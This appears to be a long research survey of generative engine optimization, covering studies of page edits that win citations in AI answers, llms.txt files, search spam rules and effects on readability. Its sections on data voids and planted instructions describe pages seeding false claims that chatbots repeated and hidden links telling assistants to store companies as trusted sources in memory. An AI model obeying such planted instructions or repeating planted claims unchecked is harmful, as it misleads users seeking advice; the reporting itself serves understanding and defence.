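The researchers also needed to measure how prominent a page was in an answer. They counted the words in each sentence that cited the page and gave later sentences less weight:

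score = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

They then rescaled the scores so that each answer's cited pages totaled 100%. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words, and each cites a different page. A plain word count would give every page 25%. With the weights, the pages score 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%, in the order they are cited. If the fourth page were cited in the third sentence too, in place of the third page, it would have half of the words but score only 38%, compared with 35% for the first page.

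Unedited pages scored 19.3 on average, close to the 20 expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of 41% and the source of the paper's well-known "up to 40%". Keyword stuffing lowered the score to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1 and keyword stuffing again lowered it. But in the main experiment the edited page was already in the top five, so extra keywords could not help it get there.

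Because the scores add up to 100, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. They saw this as a way for small sites to compete with large ones. But a page that starts with a low score can gain a large percentage and still supply little of the answer, as when its score doubles from 4 to 8.

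### Testing the edits again

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much earlier a model cited a page after an edit. They tested most of the original edits on over 16,000 documents of the six kinds that CHASE used. They added two edits, one that combined the existing edits and one that put a summary for the language model at the top of the page.

With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and document type brought a statistically significant improvement: the summary for descriptions of retail goods and of video games, and the combined edit for retail goods. No edit significantly helped pages used to answer questions. Adding statistics moved the citation 0.53 places later for web questions and 0.80 places later for debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit significantly helped any kind of page.

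The order in which the model received the pages mattered much more than the edits. Putting an unedited page first moved its citation up by 0.70 to 2.77 places, depending on the kind of document, while the best edit moved a citation up by 0.36. A writer can't choose that order directly, but if an engine passes pages to the model in search order, a high search rank helps more than any of these edits.

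Puerto and colleagues say their results look so much worse than the original ones because the measures differ, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. They add that scores in the 2023 experiment generally fell once position was included. In fact, the position-weighted score for quotations rose almost as much as the plain word count. Their explanation could still be right, because the weighted score also rises when a page gets more words in the same position.

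In tests on retail and video games, the average gain shrank steadily as more sellers used the same edit, and approached zero when all ten pages had it. This is nearly inevitable, because a product can move up only if another moves down. Sellers would still have a reason to make the edit, since they could lose places if only their competitors made it, so everyone could end up rewriting their pages for almost no advantage.

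The effect of rewriting also depends on the starting text. In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) applied ten rewriting methods to pages written by people, and the average score rose by 0.99 points, from 18.72 to 19.71. AutoGEO, the most elaborate of the ten, gained 4.13 points, while the nine original edits gained only 0.64 on average. On pages written by a language model, all nine edits lowered the score with each of the three answer-writing models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the score fell from 13.34 to between 10.92 and 12.21.

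Liu and Xu suggest that fluent, generated text leaves little to fix, so more rewriting only adds redundancy. The kind of page may also have mattered, because these were advertisements, and the instructions for writing them had already asked for impressive statistics, testimonials and the brand name in every paragraph. Adding statistics or quotations to such a page is less useful.

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the nine edits with two newer models. The table shows how much five of the edits changed a page's score in different experiments. The last column uses a different measure, the percentage of queries for which the engine cited the page at all, which started at 56.6%.

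| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Liu and Xu, human-written pages | Sourirajan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Tian and colleagues, cited at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotations | +7.9 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Statistics | +5.9 | +2.3 | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| References to sources | +5.3 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| Simpler language | +2.7 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +14.5 |
| Keyword stuffing | −1.6 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +5.9 |

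In the three later experiments, quotations never helped nearly as much as they had in 2023, so a website owner who reads that they raise visibility by 40% should expect much less. Keyword stuffing, the one clear failure of 2023, helped in all three, though only slightly in two. These differences could come from the models, the pages or the exact instructions for rewriting.

More elaborate methods do better. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to look at the competing pages and choose a combination of edits from a set of 15. This raised the score from 20.0 to 32.6 with gpt-oss-120b. Tian and colleagues built a system that compares an uncited page with a cited one, fixes the most likely fault and tries again. The system changed only about 5% of the text, and their engine then cited the page for 79.5% of the test queries. In a smaller test, they told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, and its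 citation rate rose from 39% to 48%.

Some pages still went uncited after successful repairs. The system added detailed descriptions to a university's page about its machine-learning course, but the engine kept citing Coursera, a large course platform, for the query "best online machine learning courses". Tian and colleagues think the engine favoured Coursera for its reputation, an advantage the university could not overcome by editing its page.

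In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) explain why scores for such methods are hard to compare. One method may only add a short piece of text while another may rewrite the whole page, and the second can score higher simply because it has more freedom. They propose that researchers state which part of a page an edit changes, what the edit does to it and which signal it is meant to strengthen, such as authority or relevance. Researchers would also check whether the answer still serves the person who asked. The proposal includes no experiment, so whether researchers can apply these categories consistently is untested.

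### What engines seem to reward

In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) based AutoGEO's edits on the engines' answers, whereas most of these experiments start with an edit that someone thought might work. For each query, they found the two pages that differed most in visibility and asked a language model to explain the difference. They then condensed thousands of explanations into a short list of rules, and a model rewrote pages to follow them.

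The rules from Gemini, GPT and Claude engines overlapped by 79% to 84%. One rule was to cover a topic comprehensively. The subject made more difference than the engine, since the rules for shopping queries overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for more general questions. One rule for research questions was to explain causes, while one for shopping was to give step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

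Pages rewritten to these rules scored much higher than pages with any of the nine simple edits. On a set of research questions, the score with Gemini rose from 20.2 to 43.8, while the best simple edit reached 27.8. The rules may still poorly explain why an engine chose a page, because a language model can invent a plausible explanation for any difference between two texts. Comprehensive pages may also score higher simply because they give the model more to write about.

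Wu and colleagues also found that the answers mostly did not get worse. With Gemini, scores for clarity and insight rose slightly. But with Claude, one of two scores for faithfulness to the sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on the research questions. Their claim that the method preserves answer quality is therefore too broad.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied pages that no one had edited for the test. They gave ChatGPT difficult questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and used its logs to see which pages it retrieved and which of those it cited. They then estimated how each of 15 features changed the odds of retrieval and of citation, holding the other features constant. In the table, 2 means double the odds and 0.5 means half.

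| Feature | Odds of retrieval | Odds of citation after retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Summary near the top | no clear difference | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | no clear difference | 0.75 |
| Plain-language explanations | no clear difference | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | no clear difference |

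The summary result fits the advice to answer first, since a summary did not affect retrieval but improved the odds of citation afterwards. The results for prose are harder to interpret. One BrowseComp-style question asks which football teams got two yellow cards each in an early 1990s match with a Brazilian referee. A page that can answer it will be full of names and numbers and is unlikely to contain a friendly explanation for beginners. Plain language could therefore look harmful just because of the kind of question. Tian and colleagues provide better evidence about plain language, because they simplified pages and saw citations rise compared with the same pages before the change.

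### Data voids

All of these methods are meant for a page that has competitors. In a data void, where little or no relevant material exists for a question or search term, one page may be all an answer engine finds.

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested a tip that a blog post could be enough to change what AI tools tell people, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which said that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and cited the results of a recent contest in South Dakota. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reported that the trick took him 20 minutes and that both companies' tools were soon telling people he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist.

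Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that his topic was easy to dominate because Google's data showed a flat line for searches on it. The demonstration shows how little it takes to influence an answer when there is almost no competing material, but someone who wanted to change an answer about, say, the best phone would have to compete with thousands of other pages.

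Guerra and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale. They invented 56 harmless claims, for example that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, and published one page about each. Then they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 responses. Of the 149 responses that used or cited its content, 73% didn't warn that the information was doubtful.

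The choice of website made a large difference. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56% of responses, compared with 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on new sites they had not submitted never appeared. The researchers found no clear difference between pages that had a summary, statistics, references, technical terms and safety advice and pages that had none of these. Only ten pages lacked them, so the researchers could have missed a small effect, but the results rule out a doubling of the odds of appearing. The lack of a clear difference makes sense in a void, where a page has hardly any competitors.

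Sceptical questions helped a little. They did not reliably keep the planted page out, but 41% of the responses that used or cited it included a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions. Guerra and colleagues argue that a list of search results would give people more to judge by, because they could see an odd mixture of blogs and forums with no reputable source, while a written answer can hide this.

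Publishing accurate information may not immediately stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject.

### Useful features and imitation evidence

Several of the features that answer engines reward also help human readers. A summary at the top saves time, and a section that makes sense on its own helps someone who arrives from a search. Repairing a page's code can make the page easier to use. Tian and colleagues found that the most common problem was missing information, and adding it would help people too, provided it is true.

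Figures, quotations and references are different because their value depends on facts outside the page. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, a page gave a figure for how much chocolate the Swiss eat. The rewrite attributed the figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. To check the figure, a reader would first have to find out whether such a group existed. Aggarwal and colleagues present it as an advantage that their example edits work "without adding any substantial new information".

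The advertisements that Liu and Xu generated go further. Their instructions asked for "authentic-sounding quotes about the brand", so the model had to invent customer testimonials. When the researchers removed one feature at a time from their best pages, visibility fell most without statistics and references. An honest writer can supply both, but gathering real evidence takes work, and a language model can imitate it in seconds.

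Tone can mislead in a similar way. Wen and colleagues distinguish moving evidence to the top of a page from deleting a caveat. Both edits might make the page more prominent, but only the first leaves the reader with the same information. A visibility score doesn't capture this difference, so the proposal includes a separate test of the answers' accuracy or suitability.

A feature that is harmless on a full page can cause problems when an answer engine quotes only a passage. The CORE developers' page opens with a disclosure that CORE's own authors wrote it. Someone reading the page sees this before the recommendation, but an answer engine can quote the recommendation without the disclosure.

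## Web text meant only for machines, 2023 to 2026

Writers who add quotations or summaries for an answer engine are changing a page that people read too. Since 2024, many website owners have also published separate text for programs, which few human visitors open. They do this mostly for practical reasons. An ordinary web page surrounds its information with menus, advertisements and scripts, and software often makes mistakes when removing them. Processing this clutter also costs money, because someone has to pay for the time a language model spends on each token (a word or part of a word). A plain version avoids both problems, but if it is wrong or misleading, human visitors are unlikely to notice and complain.

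### The llms.txt file

The best-known proposal came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI. In */llms.txt* (2024), Howard suggested that websites offer a short file of that name, with a summary of the site and links to its most useful pages. The file uses Markdown, a way of marking headings and links with ordinary characters. An invented bicycle repair shop might publish this one:

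```
# Harbour Street Cycles

> Repair shop for bicycles and e-bikes. Open Tuesday to Saturday.
> The shop does not sell new bicycles.

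## Services

- [Prices](/prices.md): Cost of common repairs, including labour
- [E-bikes](/e-bikes.md): Motors and batteries the shop can repair

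## Optional

- [History](/history.md): How the shop began
```

If a customer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for people, for the price of a new chain, the agent could read this file, follow the link to the price list and ignore the other pages. Links under "Optional" lead to material that an agent can skip if it has little room for more text.

In *The /llms.txt file, v2* (August 2026), Howard writes that agents use these files most for software documentation. An agent writing code needs the exact name of a command, and the file can lead it to the right reference page without making it read the rest of the manual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team publish such files for their developer documentation.

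### Copies for agents and pages that differ by visitor

Howard also proposed that sites provide a Markdown copy of any page that agents might need, at nearly the same address as the original. Howard's announcement is available in both forms, so anyone can compare them. Software can produce the copies automatically and keep them up to date, as long as it runs after every edit.

A site can also send different text to different visitors from the same address. A program requesting a page usually identifies itself, and the site's server can use that name to decide what to send. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, mentions an experiment by David McSweeney, an SEO consultant, whose test sites give AI programs a short summary with instructions for requesting more detail. He is tracking whether any agent follows the instructions. Such a summary may be accurate, but someone who checks an AI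 system's answer by opening the page in a browser will not see what the system received.

Google forbids cloaking, which means showing people and search engines different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". A site breaks the rule if it shows Google a page about travel but shows people a page about discount drugs. But a newspaper may let Google read a paywalled article, as long as Google sees what a subscriber would see. Google's rule on hidden text similarly allows text that is available only to screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

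By this standard, an honest summary for agents is probably not cloaking. But outsiders may find it hard to apply, because they would first have to discover that a second version exists. Google's John Mueller called separate Markdown pages for bots "a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Journal.

Microsoft lets site owners label the parts of a page that Bing, its search engine, may display or cite, Search Engine Journal reports. Owners can thus guide programs without writing a second text. Like XBRL labels in company accounts, the labels leave the words on the page unchanged.

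### What the files contain

Estimates of how many sites publish llms.txt vary widely. Linehan, who works for the SEO tools company Ahrefs, found that 28% of the 137,210 domains she studied that use the company's web analytics published the file in May 2026. She treats this as an upper limit because Ahrefs' customers know more about technology and SEO than most site owners.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, requested an llms.txt file from nearly five million sites, and 11.7% returned text. It chose almost all of the sites at random from those it had recently fetched successfully. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 2% for 2025 and one from Sistrix of under 0.005% of all websites. Sistrix's figure can't be right today, because Common Crawl collected more than half a million files, and there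 would have to be over ten billion websites for that to be 0.005% of them.

Many of these site owners never decided to publish the file. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files, including some of a longer variant called llms-full.txt, and found that 68% followed a template. Wix, a website builder, creates the file for every site it hosts. The table shows how much the files differ by the software that generated them.

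| Source of the file | Number of files | Median number of links | Median length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wix | 241,448 | 3 | 719 |
| All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin | 73,136 | 138 | 8,772 |
| Yoast, a WordPress plugin | 40,509 | 21 | 729 |
| GoDaddy, for domains with no website yet | 14,711 | 0 | 148 |
| Unknown | 197,612 | 11 | 1,000 |

Howard wanted a small, selective guide, but All in One SEO produces something closer to a list of every page. GoDaddy's files contain only a sales pitch for the unused domain. Wix adds a line directing agents to a service they can call instead of reading the site's pages. Half of all the files had the full structure Howard describes: a title, a summary and lists of links. Another 23% had no links, which the format allows because only the title is required.

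Some site owners misunderstood llms.txt and used it to say which AI crawlers they would admit, which is the job of robots.txt, a much older file that many crawlers obey. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files in which site owners claimed to refuse its crawler, CCBot. None of the 31 sites whose robots.txt rules it could check blocked CCBot, so their llms.txt files were wrong. A visitor might have reported a mistake like this on the home page, but hardly anyone looks at llms.txt.

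### Who requests the files

In the Ahrefs study, roughly 38,000 domains had a file, and 97% of them received no request for it in May 2026. The other 3%, about 1,100 domains, received some 22,000 requests in total, 96% of which came from programs.

| Type of program | Share of all requests |
| --- | --- |
| SEO audit tools | 21.7% |
| Tools that check, list or study llms.txt files | 12.1% |
| AI agents and the services that support them | 10.5% |
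| Crawlers that collect training data | 5.3% |
| AI assistants opening a page for a user | 2.5% |
| AI search engines | 1.1% |

The remaining requests came from people, general web crawlers and other programs. Ahrefs' own crawlers made 2,334 of the requests, slightly more than all the AI agents together. A program may also request the file without using it, so even these low figures may overstate the file's influence.

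Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requested the file more often than any AI search engine or assistant, which fits Howard's account of where the files are useful. But Linehan looked for the file only at the top level of each domain, so the study may have missed files stored with a site's software documentation. Coding agents may therefore use llms.txt more than the study found.

The study gives little reason to expect that an llms.txt file will bring citations in AI answers. No AI program requested an llms.txt file that did not exist, which suggests that these programs fetch the file only when a link or an instruction leads them to it. Linehan says that no major AI platform has committed to reading the files. Site owners have adopted them anyway, partly because AI companies might start using them later. Publishing one takes almost no effort, so site owners can do it without evidence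 that it works.

### Instructions planted for AI assistants

Mark Riedl's invisible sentence of 2023 was a harmless demonstration about himself, but by 2026 companies were planting instructions to promote their products. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The attempts came from 31 real companies, including one that sold security products, in fields that included health, finance and law. The companies hid the instructions behind links or buttons that offered something useful, such as an article summary.

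An instruction that an assistant stores in its memory could affect many later conversations, long after the user has forgotten clicking a link. Someone who asks for investment advice weeks later would have no obvious reason to suspect that the instruction had influenced the answer. Users of most assistants can review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not show how often an assistant changed its recommendations. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred when tested.

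Such instructions seem to be rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl searched the files for suspicious phrases and found mild requests, such as to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 of them (0.6%). Another 102 had promotional instructions, such as not to mention competitors. The researchers read all ten files that the search flagged as serious attempts to take control of a model. Six were false alarms, including articles that explained how language models work. The other four contained real instructions, but one was a security researcher's labelled test and three were jokes, including one that asked the model to behave like a dog. The true numbers are probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions in unfamiliar wording.

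### The rules against manipulating AI answers

Microsoft had a rule against planted instructions almost two years before Google mentioned AI answers in its spam policy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reports that sites breaking the rule can fall in Bing's rankings or disappear from them. In February 2026, Microsoft expanded the rule into a full section. It also widened its ban on keyword stuffing to cover "artificially engineered language", including text designed to trigger citations in AI answers.

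On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Search Engine Roundtable reported that day that Google had told site owners it wanted to clarify that the policy applied to all of Search. The trade site PPC Land points out that the change extended existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones. Sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from the results, either automatically or after a person at Google reviews them.

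Google does not say exactly where optimization ends and manipulation begins. Its policy clearly covers white text on a white background, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that adds a true statistic to a page only because answer engines favor pages with statistics. In its guide for site owners, published the same day, Google says that writing a separate page for each search an answer engine might make, as some publishers do, is spam if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

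### What Google's guide rejects

Google (2026) described part of the guide as "mythbusting". That part lists several popular GEO practices that site owners can ignore:

- Publishing llms.txt, Markdown copies or other special files for AI. In June, Google added that such files neither help nor harm a site, because Google Search ignores them.
- Splitting text into small chunks. Google says its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics, and that there is no ideal page length.
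- Arranging for other sites to mention a brand when the mentions are not genuine. Google says this is less helpful than it might seem.
- Adding special labels to a page's code for AI answers. Google still recommends its ordinary labels for other search features.

Google's advice applies to Google Search, not to ChatGPT or other answer engines. It mostly covers what a site needs to appear in results, and a change that isn't required for that might still help. Google's explanation about chunks is plausible for its own systems, but self-contained passages could have an advantage in engines that select text passage by passage.

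Microsoft advises publishers to keep each page to one topic, put essential information near the top and name things clearly, according to Search Engine Journal. In Bing's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, Microsoft also adopts the term GEO and argues that agents favor structured content they can verify. Most of this advice would also help human readers, and following it does not require a separate text for machines.

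Google briefly seemed inconsistent about llms.txt. Days after the guide appeared, Google's Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, a tool that tests websites. According to Lighthouse's documentation, agents might take longer to understand a site without the file. Linehan quotes Mueller as saying that the file is "not done for search" and is a "temporary crutch" that may save coding tools some tokens. Both positions make sense if coding agents use the file and Google Search does not.

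Separate text for machines may also become less useful as agents get better at using ordinary pages. The guide describes agents that operate a browser and can examine a screenshot of the page, its underlying structure and the information it provides for screen readers. Site owners could help such agents by making their pages more accessible, which would also help blind visitors.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* that Google expanded the guide in early December. Google now asks site owners to check their pages for factual errors and explains how to use new data on visitors from AI answers. Owners can see which pages attract the most clicks and which groups of searches are growing, and Google suggests using the growing ones "to get ideas on what to create next". This feedback is far better than what publishers had before and could help them answer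 questions their readers have, but Demand Media also chose its topics from search data.

### Signs of enforcement

Google was already acting against some of these tactics before it changed the policy. One common tactic is a "best of" list in which a company ranks its own product first, hoping that AI systems will repeat the recommendation. *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (Search Engine Roundtable, April 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson said the company knew about these lists and worked to combat them.

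Earlier that year, the search consultant Lily Ray had found that several software companies lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in Google within weeks. Search Engine Land reports that the losses were concentrated in sections with dozens or hundreds of such lists. Google had not confirmed any update at the time. Many of the lists had little new except "2026" in the title, so Google may have demoted them simply because they were poor pages.

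Ray later tested 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a page on which a brand ranked itself first, they left that brand out of their recommendations 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). This suggests that a citation often helps a company less than it hopes, since Google may use the company's list to recommend its competitors. The result does not prove that Google penalizes these brands. Testing that would require knowing how often Google recommends similar brands that do not publish such lists. Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject, because she advises companies that have lost rank.

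Google released four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026. Site owners' reports suggested that the August update mainly hit mass-produced AI content (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). In October, some SEO consultants thought that Google was also issuing more penalties by hand, though Schwartz (2026), in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, says only that it "may be". Enforcement against poor content has probably increased, but it is hard to tell how much of it targets attempts to influence AI answers, because a site with thousands of worthless pages breaks the older rules whether or not its owner also hopes to influence a chatbot.

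An interviewer asked Mueller in October about using lists to rank well in AI search. He advised against such tactics and said Google's systems would eventually catch up (*John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, 2026). He may be right, but a tactic can pay well in the meantime, and Demand Media had about five years before Google's Panda update.

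## Whether people can still read what is written for machines

Spam rules target deception, but an honest page can also get worse for people when its author writes with software in mind. Whether it does depends on which part of human legibility one looks at:

- **Ease of reading** is how much work each sentence takes. Researchers estimate it with formulas, ask readers for their impressions or, better, test what readers understood.
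- **Effort to find the point** is how long someone needs to reach the sentence they came for.
- **Distinctness** is how much a text differs from others on its subject. Someone who opens three pages and finds the same phrases in each has learned little from the second and third.
- **Ability to check claims** depends on whether a reader can trace a statement to a source and inspect it.

An edit can improve a text in one way and damage it in another. Deleting a paragraph's references, for example, makes it easier to read but harder to check. The highly ranked pages that Bevendorff and colleagues studied scored as easier to read but had more repetitive wording. Readers in the medical study praised the structure of optimized pages but rated them as less expert.

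### The argument over documentation

Technical writers have argued about this more than most, because AI agents already make up much of their audience. In the I'd Rather Be Writing podcast *Writing for an audience of agents*, the host cites figures from Mintlify, which runs documentation sites for software makers, showing that agents and people each account for about 45% of visits to such sites. Mintlify sells tools for serving agents, so it has an interest in a high figure for agents.

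Some writers welcome the need to write for machines. Gustafson argues in *AI is accidently making documentation accessible* that agents give companies a reason to write documentation as they always should have, with sensible headings, explicit language and fewer assumptions about what the reader knows. This also helps people who use assistive technology or read in a second language. For example, neither a screen reader user nor a model that receives only the extracted text can see that a warning belongs to the step printed beside it. Writing "Before step 3, unplug the printer" makes the connection clear to both.

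Fabrizio Ferri-Benedetti, a technical writer, agrees up to a point. In Passo.uno's *Should you write documentation differently for LLMs?* (2025), he suggests that demand from AI may finally bring money for accessibility work. But he wants companies to keep writing for people and change only the packaging, by adding labels and offering formats that software can easily download. He thinks altering the content to suit a model harms human readers and "poisons the AI well".

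Relying on packaging alone is a problem because people and models can handle different amounts of text. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, points out in *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience* that documentation for people often spreads a subject over many short pages with illustrations. A model may do better with one long file that describes every function of a program, which a person would find "painful to navigate and read".

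Ethan Palm, who writes Mintlify's own documentation, used to believe that good writing for people would also work for agents. He now thinks agents may need every detail about a product, but says, "I don't want to read 2,000 words for a procedure". His solution is to put the exhaustive pages in directories that agents can find but human visitors normally don't see. Visitors avoid the extra detail, but they are also unlikely to notice any mistakes in it.

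### One paragraph written both ways

Many writers have only one version of a page and try to make each passage make sense on its own, in case an answer engine retrieves it without the rest. The table shows how this might change a paragraph from the manual for an invented backup program.

| | For someone reading the page | For a program that may see only this passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | To change this, open Settings and pick another time. If the computer is asleep at that hour, the backup runs when it wakes. If it is off, the backup waits until the next night. | To change the time of the nightly backup in Fernsave 4 for Windows, open the Fernsave Settings window and pick another time. If the Windows computer is asleep at the scheduled backup time, Fernsave 4 runs the nightly backup when the computer wakes. If the Windows computer is off at the scheduled backup time, Fernsave 4 waits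 until the next night to run the nightly backup. |
| Words | 34 | 66 |

The second version is nearly twice as long but adds only the program's name, its version and the operating system. Someone reading the manual from the top already knows all three, and twenty such paragraphs would repeat the name eighty times. But the first version doesn't make clear on its own what "this" refers to, so the longer one is better for a program that retrieves only that passage and for a person who arrives from a search.

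A heading such as "Changing the backup time in Fernsave 4 for Windows" would supply the missing context, so the short paragraph could stay as it is. This works only if the answer engine keeps each heading with the passage below it, and a writer usually can't tell whether it does.

Palm suspects that most visitors to his site stay on the home page and ask its AI assistant their questions. For them, the wording of the manual matters less than the wording of the assistant's answer, at least until they want to check the answer.

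### What readers think of polished prose

The documentation debate rests mostly on professional experience, but better evidence exists on a related practice, using a language model to improve one's prose. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied 37,760 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. A little over half dated from 2020 to 2022, and the rest from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Between the two periods, plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common relative to "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently".

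The field itself changed in those years, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text". Many of the same everyday words shifted, which suggests that language models caused much of the change in style. The rewrites had longer words and, on most measures, a less varied vocabulary. GPT-3.5 also often removed references to other work.

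Twenty NLP researchers then compared 200 of the originals with their rewrites, with two people judging each pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, they favoured the rewrites by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The difference for trustworthiness was 0.08, which could be due to chance. The rewriting made passages seem clearer, but it also made their vocabulary less varied and removed some of what a reader would need to check them.

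The clarity result shows only which text the judges said they read more smoothly, since nobody tested whether they understood it better. Several of the requests to GPT-3.5 had asked for clearer writing, and the researchers chose the pairs from the 300 in which the rewrite differed most from the original, so a typical rewrite may matter less to readers. Bias towards AI probably doesn't explain the result, since the five judges the researchers interviewed were mostly negative about text from language models.

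Other readers have reacted similarly to text that a model wrote from scratch. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI-generated text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that a human had written the more readable text.

Readability formulas can rate text as harder to read even when its sentence structure has become simpler. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, cites a study of preprints that found this pattern between 2022 and 2023, when scores on a Flesch formula fell by 5.6% (lower scores mean harder text). Such formulas penalize long words like "utilize", even if an expert reader barely notices them.

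### A narrower range of styles

The diversity of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, according to a University of Southern California study reported in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*. Speech has changed too. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 740,000 hours of podcasts and academic talks. According to Mezeklieva, the use of words ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "boast", grew by roughly 25% to 50% a year compared with similar words. The growth appeared in podcasts about science, business and education, but not in those about sports or religion.

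A smaller study shows how easy it is to overstate this effect. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) compared random excerpts from the guidance of Historic England, a public body that looks after old buildings, with guidance that ChatGPT had edited or generated. The ChatGPT texts had a narrower spread of scores on only one of four readability formulas, and about the same spread on the other three. On that one, a Flesch formula, the standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 2.9, while the average hardly changed. A second AI tool, HAZEL, narrowed the spread on all four, but even that is weak evidence, because the researchers did not compare the same passages before and after editing.

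These findings mainly concern writing with AI rather than writing for AI. A scientist who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract usually wants to please human colleagues, and people chatting on a podcast are unlikely to be trying to get an answer engine to cite them. Studies that compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release can't separate writing for AI from writing with it, because they sort texts by date and not by purpose.

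Writing for machines can itself narrow style through herding, where writers copy the winning documents. But the evidence for this is mixed, since the documents in CHASE were about as varied after 20 rounds of such copying as they were at the start. Many optimized pages probably do share the style of AI-generated text, because their owners use a language model to optimize them.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, found this overlap when they tested programs meant to detect generative engine optimization. One program, which classified pages by their vocabulary, seemed to work well overall, but its false-alarm rate differed by 56 percentage points between unoptimized AI-generated pages and unoptimized human-written ones. It had apparently learned to recognize the style of language models more than signs of optimization. A person who complains that a page sounds "written for AI"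 could easily make the same mistake.

### Writers who avoid sounding like a model

Some writers are instead trying to make their prose look less like AI writing. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI at the Poynter Institute, told Axios that he avoids em dashes because readers might take them as a sign of AI. Some students reportedly add mistakes on purpose. They have some reason to, since one university's guidance, quoted by Mezeklieva, treats "atypically correct" grammar as a warning sign.

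The word "delve" may show the same thing on a larger scale. Its use in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. After researchers pointed this out in early 2024, it became less common in preprint abstracts, while "significant", another word ChatGPT often uses but one that had drawn less attention, kept spreading. Authors may have deleted "delve" to avoid suspicion, but newer models also use it less, which could explain part of the decline.

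Mezeklieva tested what happens when people keep trying to sound human. She had GPT-5.2 write 21 news articles of about 200 words and recruited 105 native English speakers to edit them in 21 chains of five. The first person in each chain edited the article to make a professor more likely to believe a human wrote it, and each later person did the same to the previous person's version. From the second round on, participants also saw two examples in which GPT-5.2 had imitated the previous person's edits, as future models might do after learning from such text.

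All but five participants thought they had made the text more convincing, and four of those five were in the last two rounds. Many said they had chosen simpler words, shortened sentences or cut examples. Word variety fell steadily, by about 10 points a round on a measure where texts near the start of the chains scored roughly 115 to 290. It also fell when Mezeklieva pooled all the texts from a round, so participants were not making up for their narrower vocabularies by choosing different words from one another. Sentence structure did not change, and a small rise in errors could have been due to chance.

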